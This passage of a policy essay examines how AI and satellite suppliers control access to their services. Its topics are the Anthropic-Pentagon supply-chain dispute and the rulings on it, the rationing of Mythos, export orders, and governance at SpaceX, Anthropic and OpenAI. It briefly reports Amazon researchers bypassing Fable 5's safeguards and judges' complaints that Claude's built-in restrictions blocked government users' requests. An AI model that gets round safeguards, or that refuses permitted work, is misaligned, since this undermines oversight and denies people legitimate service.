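Anthropic's control over a delivered model also takes effect much more slowly than SpaceX's control over a terminal. If Anthropic stopped supplying the Pentagon, the copies already installed would keep working, and the military would feel the loss gradually as its models fell behind newer ones. But an agency that reaches Claude over the internet, instead of running its own copy, is in much the same position as a Starlink subscriber.

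### The California ruling

Hegseth had invoked two laws. A 2010 law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 defines the risk more broadly. Challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so on 9 March Anthropic filed one case there and another in the federal district court in San Francisco. Anthropic (2026) stressed in its appeal brief that the two designations were made under separate legal authorities.

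In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the designation under the 2010 law, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the 2010 law is aimed at covert sabotage and does not cover a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis to forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

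Lin relied heavily on what officials had written. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had complained in a memo of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also thought the government had not acted as if it really feared sabotage. It had threatened to compel Anthropic's help days before calling the company a danger, and in April it was discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model.

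The threats to compel Anthropic and to exclude it are less contradictory than they look, because a supplier can be both essential and risky. The more an army needs a product, the more damage its supplier can do by withholding it. Ukraine's reliance on SpaceX is an example. That argument supports compelling the supplier or looking for a second one, but it doesn't explain why an official who thought Anthropic might secretly tamper with its models would want to force it to keep providing them.

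Lin's inference that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by accepting the Pentagon's terms is doubtful. She based it on the government's lawyers later saying that they feared tampering regardless of the contract's terms. But on 24 February Hegseth had offered to let Anthropic avoid punishment by accepting the Pentagon's terms, and he probably would not have designated it if it had signed.

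### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The appeals court was more deferential from the start, declining on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the Pentagon's choice of AI suppliers during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it "might not work in ways the government wants", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

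On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, in an opinion written by Katsas and joined by Rao. The case depended on the meaning of two verbs in the 2018 law, which covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read "manipulate" as "skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "decline to grant or allow", so that neither verb requires secrecy or a bad motive. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, supported Anthropic in court. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

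Anthropic had argued that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'". According to Bot Mutiny, the majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The majority's point was that the Pentagon will need newer versions, and that Anthropic decides how those will behave. This argument does not depend on Anthropic being able to alter a copy it has delivered.

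That is a sensible account of how dependence on an AI supplier works, but a less convincing answer to the evidence about testing, since the Pentagon can examine each new version and decline to install it. The majority also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The judges shared Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

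The majority did not require Hegseth to try a milder measure first. It accepted that he could make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. It also excused his failure to give Anthropic advance notice, because the company later had a chance to object and did not change his mind. On free speech, it found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulating AI.

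Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The 2018 law lists manipulation alongside sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, so she read the term as covering only deliberate and deceptive acts. She did not think Congress meant to include "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and being treated as a national security threat.

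The two courts' definitions differ but do not conflict, because the courts were interpreting different laws. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law. The courts do conflict on why the government punished Anthropic. The timing supports the appeals court on the exclusion from defence work, since Hegseth made an explicit demand and carried out his threat when Anthropic refused. Lin's explanation fits the other measures better, because a disagreement over a Pentagon contract gave the government no reason to ban Claude from the Treasury or to forbid an arms manufacturer to use it for payroll.

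On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

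### How long the switch took

Civilian agencies dropped Claude almost at once. The government's personnel office blocked access on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed Claude by the end of the following week. The Pentagon also found another supplier quickly, as OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break.

Replacing Claude inside military systems was a bigger job. In the first week of March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days, until the beginning of September, to remove Anthropic's products. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) describes the appeals court's decision of 25 September as allowing the Pentagon "to continue to remove" Claude. This suggests that the work was unfinished after more than six months, but one phrase in a news report is weak evidence, and some units may have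 switched much earlier.

Replacing Claude was difficult partly because contractors had built it into their own products or used it to make them. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members would have to re-engineer what they sold to the government. But the Pentagon had advantages that few customers could count on. It could choose from several rival suppliers, its installed copies of Claude kept running, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the move. Ukrainian troops around Kherson had no such transition when their terminals lost service.

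Even then, the government did not avoid Anthropic altogether, which may reflect how hard it is to replace a supplier that has the best product for a particular job. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Mythos around April. If the reports are right, one branch of the department was adopting Anthropic's newest model while others were removing its older ones.

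### Who should decide

Lin's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, described the underlying disagreement fairly. Anthropic says that Claude isn't ready for these uses and that customers must agree not to attempt them. The Pentagon says that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do.

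The Pentagon's case starts with accountability. Americans can vote out a president who misuses the armed forces, and Congress can change the law or withhold money, but voters and Congress have no such control over Amodei. Anthropic also has to set its limits before knowing what the country will face. A commander might meet an enemy whose weapons react faster than any human can, and a contract written in peacetime would rule out responding in kind. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes a narrower argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He objects to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of an essential AI system keeps control over lawful military uses. An officer who isn't sure whether a tool will work, or whether using it breaches a contract, may plan without it.

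Anthropic can reply that it knows how its models fail and can set limits on that basis, as an aircraft maker can state a plane's maximum safe altitude without taking command of the air force. The surveillance limit is harder to justify this way because it rests partly on a moral judgement, but people and companies may usually decline work they think is wrong. The government also makes the initial decision about what is lawful, often in secret when surveillance is involved, so a supplier that accepts "all lawful uses" is relying on the customer's lawyers.

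There is more agreement here than the insults suggest. Thayer says that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business. Lin says that the Pentagon is free to choose another vendor, and Amodei offered to help it do so. If the Pentagon had simply stopped buying Claude, elected officials would have kept their authority over the military and Anthropic would have kept its limits. The government responds that ordinary purchasing rules don't adequately protect it when Anthropic is a subcontractor and Claude is part of a product the Pentagon buys from another company. This is a real problem, but Michael did not mention it in his memo, and the Pentagon could require contractors to disclose which models they use.

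A supplier's refusal carries more power when the buyer has fewer alternatives. Hegseth said he had many other vendors. If so, Anthropic's limits constrained Anthropic more than they constrained him. The limits would be much closer to a veto if Claude were the only model good enough for the task, or if every leading developer insisted on the same terms. Elected officials would then have to persuade a handful of executives before the military could do something the law allowed. But the designation also pushes developers towards uniform terms, in this case the Pentagon's. A government that can punish any supplier for setting limits removes one of the few outside checks on how it uses AI.

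### A stated limit and an unannounced cutoff

Anthropic met Daniel Newman's conditions for a supplier that sets limits, because both of its limits were in the terms from the start and the Pentagon, not Anthropic, asked to change them. Strictly speaking, the limits were discretionary refusals of service, since no law required them. But Anthropic never withdrew anything the Pentagon had been entitled to use, and the Pentagon ended the relationship.

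SpaceX behaved differently in Ukraine. The Ukrainians discovered the boundary off Crimea when their boats lost connection, and after the slowdown of October 2026 they could not find out who had ordered it. A customer that knows the limits can buy a second system for the uses its supplier forbids, or choose another supplier. It can also argue about the terms while no lives depend on the outcome, as Amodei and Michael did for three months.

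Stating a limit in advance does not prevent every surprise, because "mass surveillance" and "lethal autonomous warfare" are broad terms, and a supplier and a military could disagree in good faith about whether they cover a particular operation. Stanciuc notes that the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over whether their contract covered Claude's use in an overseas operation. Such a disagreement is less dangerous when the supplier cannot act on its own interpretation until the operation is over. Refusals trained into a model are riskier because they take effect immediately and may not match the contract. A developer that wants the military to rely on its stated limits would have to disclose those refusals too.

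The D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law gives suppliers a reason to hide their limits on military use. If motive and openness don't matter, a company that tells the Pentagon what it will refuse provides evidence for its own exclusion, while one that builds the same refusals into its model without disclosing them may escape notice. The reading also applies well beyond AI. SpaceX can stop a terminal from working while a soldier is using it, which Anthropic cannot do to a delivered copy of Claude. Under the majority's definition, SpaceX would seem to be the clearer supply-chain risk, however good its reasons for slowing the service.

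## How AI suppliers decide who gets access

The Pentagon already had Claude when its dispute with Anthropic began, but suppliers have refused other governments and companies a model or withdrawn a service from them. In 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority owners in China, and Microsoft disabled services that an Israeli intelligence unit was using. In 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model to a short list of organisations.

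### A head start for defenders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic decided against a general release and instead limited access to an allow-list, like the register of Starlink terminals in Ukraine. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the programme, which gave Mythos to eleven named partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

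There is a good safety reason for such a list. Mythos can help people repair software flaws, but it can also help them use those flaws to break in. Breaking in is often quicker, because an attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a defender has to confirm each report, write a patch and get it to everyone who runs the software. By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes checking and patching them as the new bottleneck. If everyone had received Mythos on the same day, attackers could have used many of those flaws before anyone fixed them. Giving the people who maintain widely used software a head start also helps those who never use the model, since a repair to Linux protects any server that installs it, in any country.

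Some security experts thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Bruce Schneier called the launch "very much a PR play", though he agreed with those alarmed by its implications, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. Stanislav Fort, who founded the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect a flaw that Anthropic had presented as a discovery by Mythos. Recognising a flaw that someone has already found is probably easier than finding it first, so this doesn't show that the models are equal, but it does suggest that Mythos's head start would be short. Anthropic itself expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. The restriction on access also failed on the day of the launch, when a few members of a private online forum got into Mythos without being on the list.

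Organisations outside the programme benefited less from the head start. Banks and power companies run some programs written only for them, which Apple and Google have no reason to check. Patches can also increase the danger for organisations that install them slowly, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. The choice of partners therefore also determined which organisations could examine their own systems first, and all eleven named partners were American.

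Restricting access to Claude Mythos may also have helped one attacker. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relays a report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos to attack, with about six Anthropic engineers working inside the agency. If that is right, foreign governments were waiting for permission to defend themselves with Mythos while an American agency was already using it for offence.

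### Asking to join

Requests from abroad began within days. Three Indian payment companies, Razorpay, Pine Labs and Paytm's owner One97 Communications, asked for access to Mythos to test their own systems, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). Anthropic had invited maintainers of open-source software to apply but had announced no procedure for foreign banks or governments.

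A representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic officials for Mythos at a private meeting in Singapore, and they refused on the spot, according to a New York Times report summarised in The European Conservative's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted “Mythos” AI Model*. Telecom Live's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks* adds that American officials believed Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. The refusal was no surprise, because Anthropic had said at the launch that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI.

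The European Union had to press for access to Mythos, even though it is an ally. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to get the model. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice. European Commission officials then planned a trip to San Francisco to ask for access. Days later, Anthropic agreed to let ENISA into the programme, making it the first EU body to join, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

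On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries but did not publish their names. Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India* (2026) reports that the Financial Times listed India, Japan, South Korea and much of western Europe among the countries, and NATO and Samsung among the members. Anthropic said that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic and, for most members, could affect more than 100 million people. Each member also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

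This is a sensible way to ration a dangerous tool, but it favours companies with customers worldwide. Fewer than 20 countries have 100 million inhabitants. A power company that supplies the whole of Portugal or Kenya would fall well short, even though its failure would be a national emergency. Anthropic did not apply the figure to every member, so such a company might still get in, but that would depend on Anthropic's judgement.

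ENISA did not begin testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 until September. Anthropic and European officials had spent months negotiating the terms, which limit the agency to defensive use, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Some of the delay came from European officials, who needed a framework for secure access. But The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that ENISA had OpenAI's new model within about a week of its release. The Commission had said it would use its powers under the EU's AI Act, enforceable from August, if it needed them to get Mythos. It has not said whether that threat made any difference.

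### Washington's say over the list

Anthropic itself drew up the first list of organisations with access to Mythos, after briefing American officials. At the end of April it wanted to add about 70 more, but the White House objected, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The White House objected because of the risk of misuse and because Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve the newcomers without slowing the service to the government, including the NSA. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

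The second objection came from White House officials, who were protecting the government's own supply as a customer. They were also negotiating to bring Mythos into federal agencies, despite the Pentagon's designation. Their objection does not seem to have had legal force. Five weeks later, after consulting the government, Anthropic added twice as many organisations as it had first proposed.

The next intervention did have legal force. On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Mythos 5 was for trusted partners, and Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, was for the public. On 12 June Anthropic received an export-control order barring every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from both. It could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone. SpaceX similarly has difficulty telling who is using a terminal.

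Officials had acted on a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If so, the order took Fable away from its users but did little to stop attackers from finding such flaws. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would obey. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set by law, and complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

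*'Way out of line'* (Hale, 2026) reports that someone had sued the government over the restrictions by 24 June. The restrictions ended through negotiation instead. Anthropic trained a new filter to block the Amazon technique, and on 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed the company to restore Mythos 5 for trusted cyber defenders (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). The government lifted the controls four days later, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

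Customers at least knew that evening who had cut them off, whereas weeks after its Starshield service slowed down, Ukraine still could not establish who was responsible. Responsibility became less clear once the order was no longer in force. Anthropic at first restored Mythos 5 only to approved American organisations, and said it was coordinating with the government about the rest. Without a formal ban, a foreign member could not tell whether it was waiting for Anthropic or for the US government.

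In September, Britain's AI Security Institute also went without access to a new model, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The institute is a government body that tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left it out of such tests. Anthropic said only that the model was available to some American organisations and that it was working with the government to widen access. About two weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold new models back from the British until American officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a senior official's explanation: "Because they're American companies".

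Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, privately lobbied the US administration, which by 11 October had restored the institute's access to unreleased models, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). A close ally with an experienced testing body could regain access within weeks. A poorer country with less influence in Washington might be ignored, and the Indian payment companies would have had to ask their government to appeal on their behalf.

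Anthropic has since made access less dependent on personal contacts. In October it replaced the original list with a three-tier verification programme that security professionals can apply to, and in November it offered Mythos 5.2 through the programme. American public-sector security teams can use that version on Amazon's government cloud, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

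A change in August may matter more to outsiders. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanning service in which Mythos examines a customer's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer cannot instruct the model to do anything else, such as write an attack. This reduces the conflict between safety and fair access, because a foreign bank can have its systems checked without getting a tool for breaking into someone else's. But customers still have to let an American company's model read their code, which a foreign defence ministry would be reluctant to do, and Anthropic can withdraw the service.

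### Ownership as a bar

On 4 September 2025, without any order from Washington, Anthropic barred any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of a place where Claude is unavailable, wherever the organisation operates. The ban includes companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in such places. Anthropic had already refused to serve companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, as Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reports, but some Chinese groups were using Claude through subsidiaries in other countries.

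Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives two main reasons for not selling to majority Chinese-owned companies. Chinese law can force them to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their managers want. They could also use Claude to improve their own AI by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. The rule could apply to ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic to stop selling AI services to majority Chinese-owned groups*. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that an executive put the cost to Anthropic in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and that no American AI company had adopted such a policy before.

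That cost makes it harder to dismiss the security argument as a cover for commercial interest, although Anthropic also benefits commercially from keeping Claude's answers away from competitors. The rule's weakness is that it judges customers by their owners and ignores their conduct. A Chinese-owned accounting firm in Singapore loses access to Claude even if it has never shared anything with Beijing. Anthropic announced no appeal procedure or notice period, so the firm can only find new owners or another supplier. It could use an open-weight model, which it can run without the developer's consent.

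Anthropic cut off existing customers at its own discretion, since no law required it to. The cutoff resembles a trade sanction, which a government would normally impose and a court might review. The 50% figure gives some certainty only to companies above it, because Anthropic can still decide that a minority owner controls a company below it.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's decision later that month concerned what a customer had done. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call jointly reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, was keeping a vast archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft, whose terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians, hired an outside law firm to investigate.

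On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report. The company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of the Israeli defence ministry and had discussed the decision with the ministry. It continued other work for Israel, including cybersecurity.

Microsoft had not discovered the archive by monitoring its customer. Smith said that investigators, to respect customers' privacy, did not look at the ministry's data and relied on Microsoft's own records, such as accounts and internal messages. An earlier review, published in May, had found no evidence that anyone had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza. A supplier that promises its customers privacy may need a journalist or whistleblower to tell it when one of them breaks its rules. Anthropic would have the same difficulty with the Pentagon's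 copies of Claude.

Unit 8200 had little need to appeal. Microsoft's announcement came seven weeks after the first article, and the Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands within days of that article and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. The decision therefore ended Microsoft's part in the surveillance, but not necessarily the surveillance itself. The Palestinians whose calls were in the archive had no contract with Microsoft and no way to demand an investigation. If Amazon took the data, they would have to hope that its rules were as strict and that someone would expose the breach again.

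### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can also withhold a model by never offering it to anyone. Anthropic and its partners had used Mythos Preview for some weeks before the April announcement, and by then it had found serious flaws in software that every government relies on. Until Anthropic briefed American officials, governments presumably did not know the model existed, so they could not ask for it or judge the danger.

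Keeping a new model inside the company is often the cautious choice, since the developer needs time to test it and build safeguards. But the developer can keep using the model while no government, including its own, has access to it. In June Anthropic promised designated American agencies early access to models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that the agencies could test them before broad release. The promise is voluntary and does not cover foreign governments, and it is unclear how it would apply to a model that Anthropic never meant to release.

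The American government can restrict a company's internal use of an AI model when it knows the model exists. Its June order applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it restricted internal use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as well as sales. Both models were already public knowledge, but officials would first have to learn of an unannounced model from the developer or from someone who works there.

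## Who inside a company can overrule its leader

If only people inside a company know about a decision, only they can stop it before it takes effect. Their power to do so differs greatly between SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI. Nobody at SpaceX can remove Elon Musk against his will. Anthropic and OpenAI have each given a body with a public mission the power to choose directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but he returned as chief executive within five days.

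### The 2017 emails

In 2017, when OpenAI was a nonprofit laboratory with little to sell, its founders argued about who would be able to overrule its leader. It needed more money than donors were likely to give, so they discussed setting up a for-profit company. According to OpenAI's later account, Musk, then its main donor, wanted to be chief executive, with a majority of the shares and initial control of the board. In an email he promised that this control would "change quickly" as the board grew to about 12 people.

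On 20 September Ilya Sutskever, writing also for his fellow founder Greg Brockman, told Musk that the plan gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most tasks). Musk had feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind laboratory, might create an AI dictatorship. Sutskever shared that fear and thought it was a bad idea to build a structure that would let Musk become a dictator. He also had doubts about Sam Altman, and asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk replied that he had had enough, and left the board the following February.

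The emails became public in 2024 during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and each side released the ones that helped its case. Sutskever and Brockman also wanted influence for themselves. But Sutskever objected to what the structure would allow, and that objection holds even if Musk meant to give up control.

### Musk's votes at SpaceX

At SpaceX, Musk has the kind of control that the other founders refused him at OpenAI. The Class A shares that SpaceX sells to the public carry one vote each, and its Class B shares carry ten. According to the company's prospectus, Musk holds 82% of the votes, nearly all through Class B shares. Class B holders alone elect 51% of the directors, and only they can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. Because he owns most of the Class B shares, investment fund overseers noted in a letter that "as a mathematical matter" he would have to vote against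 himself to lose his job (Fortune, 2026).

The board could vote against Musk, but he could then replace the directors. SpaceX may also skip the usual stock-exchange requirement that most directors be independent, because one shareholder controls the company.

SpaceX's shareholders have little chance of stopping Elon Musk in court. To sue on the company's behalf, they need 3% of its shares, worth about $53 billion at the listing price. They would generally have to prove fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law. An order to cut off an army's satellite service would rarely meet that test, even if it cost SpaceX a large contract.

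SpaceX told investors that it is "highly dependent" on Musk, who also runs Tesla and does not work for SpaceX full time. Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026) adds that his outside entanglements, such as his White House post and the dispute in Brazil, could threaten the company's government business. These warnings are about losing Musk or losing business because of him, but a foreign army has more reason to worry about what he might order while he is in charge.

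Succession is also a concern. *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) notes that if Musk died or became incapacitated, control of SpaceX would presumably pass to his heirs or to the managers of his trusts, whom the prospectus does not name.

A founder who can't be outvoted can spend years developing a reusable rocket despite investors' objections, and it is clear who is responsible for the company's strategy. But only the employees who receive a bad order can stop it, and those who received the Kherson order in 2022 reportedly carried it out.

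### Satellites, rockets and rented computers

When SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, it also acquired the social network X, which xAI had absorbed a year earlier. Musk already controlled all three companies, so the merger gave him little new power over xAI. But it put satellites, rockets, a social network and AI models under a single board that he can replace. An investor or official who wants to restrain him in one of these businesses now has to deal with the company that runs all of them.

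The merger also put SpaceX in the business of renting computing power to other AI developers. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity in SpaceX's Colossus data centres, according to the prospectus, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). A month later Google agreed to pay $920 million a month until mid-2029, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reported in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that by late November SpaceX was making more than half its money from renting computing power to these two rivals.

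Either side could end Anthropic's agreement on 90 days' notice, so it was less secure than its end date suggested. Musk described it as a 180-day lease that could be cancelled on those terms afterwards. He promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp" but said SpaceX might need the capacity back, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*.

He also claimed that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. The press release did not mention this condition, and Fortune (2026) and Euronews (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the contract did. Willison presumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm and called the condition a new supply chain risk for Anthropic.

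Even without the condition, SpaceX could withdraw the capacity for any reason with ninety days' notice. The condition would matter mainly if it let SpaceX withdraw the capacity immediately. Ninety days is far more warning than Ukrainian troops had, but it isn't much time to find another data centre of that size.

The two companies have since agreed on longer terms. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared their filings and found that Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. Neither company can give notice before January 2027 on one agreement or March 2027 on the other.

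This money probably restrains Musk more than his board does, since SpaceX would lose its largest customer if it withdrew the capacity. Anthropic also has other suppliers, with computing commitments that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts at roughly $800 billion. But SpaceX competes with Anthropic as well as supplying it, and if chips became scarce, Musk might prefer to use them for his own models. Musk compares the arrangement to SpaceX's practice of launching competitors' satellites on fair terms, but in both cases the competitors depend on him to keep the terms fair.

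### Anthropic's trustees and founders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public mission alongside shareholders' returns. In 2023 it added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some directors. The number they could elect was to rise in stages from one of five to three, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic promised that they would elect a majority of the board within four years.

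The trustees can't cancel an order from Amodei, but they can choose directors who would cancel it or dismiss him. Choosing new directors could take too long to stop a decision that takes effect within hours. Still, a chief executive who knows the board can dismiss him has a reason to consult it first.

Anthropic's plan for a stock-market listing, filed in October 2026, would give the founders a separate source of power. The public could buy only one of the company's five classes of common stock (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A single special share would give seven founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while the Trust would still elect most of the board, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). An eighth co-founder, Ben Mann, is not in the group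 (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that they can overrule the Trust if employees support them. The Trust would take over only once enough founders had left.

The founders' share could protect Anthropic from investors who want faster profits and less caution. Control is also shared among seven people, whereas one person controls SpaceX. But the Trust would be weakest when it might matter most, if the founders and employees wanted to release a model that the trustees thought too dangerous.

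So far the Trust has used its power to appoint directors, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. There seems to be no public case of it removing a director, or of its directors blocking something Amodei wanted. They may have had no reason to, or they may have settled disagreements privately. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. When Anthropic announced a recent trustee, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, it quoted the Trust's chair praising his background in law, governance and international affairs, which fits that description.

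### How OpenAI's board lost

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal power to do so, and their duty was to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors. But they gave no details, and they told Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, only shortly before the announcement.

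Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to go. Many of them stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Sutskever had warned Musk about one-man control in 2017 and had voted to dismiss Altman, but he signed the letter too. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

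A review by the law firm WilmerHale concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Two months later Helen Toner, one of the four directors, said the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. The employees were the strongest check inside OpenAI and used their power to protect Altman, but some might have sided with the board if it had told them such things in November 2023. The episode therefore doesn't prove that a board can never remove a popular founder, but it does show that legal control gives a board little power if the staff can leave together and a richer company will hire them.

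In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, and its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares. The foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt a model's release. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, negotiated these terms with OpenAI. On questions of safety and security, Delaware requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.

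The foundation's independence from the company is limited. At the time of the restructuring, all its directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. If the foundation wanted to overrule the company, most of its directors would be overruling a board they also sat on. Delaware therefore gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors who do not serve on the company's board. There seems to be no public case of the safety committee stopping a release that Altman wanted.

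### Could these checks replace public ones?

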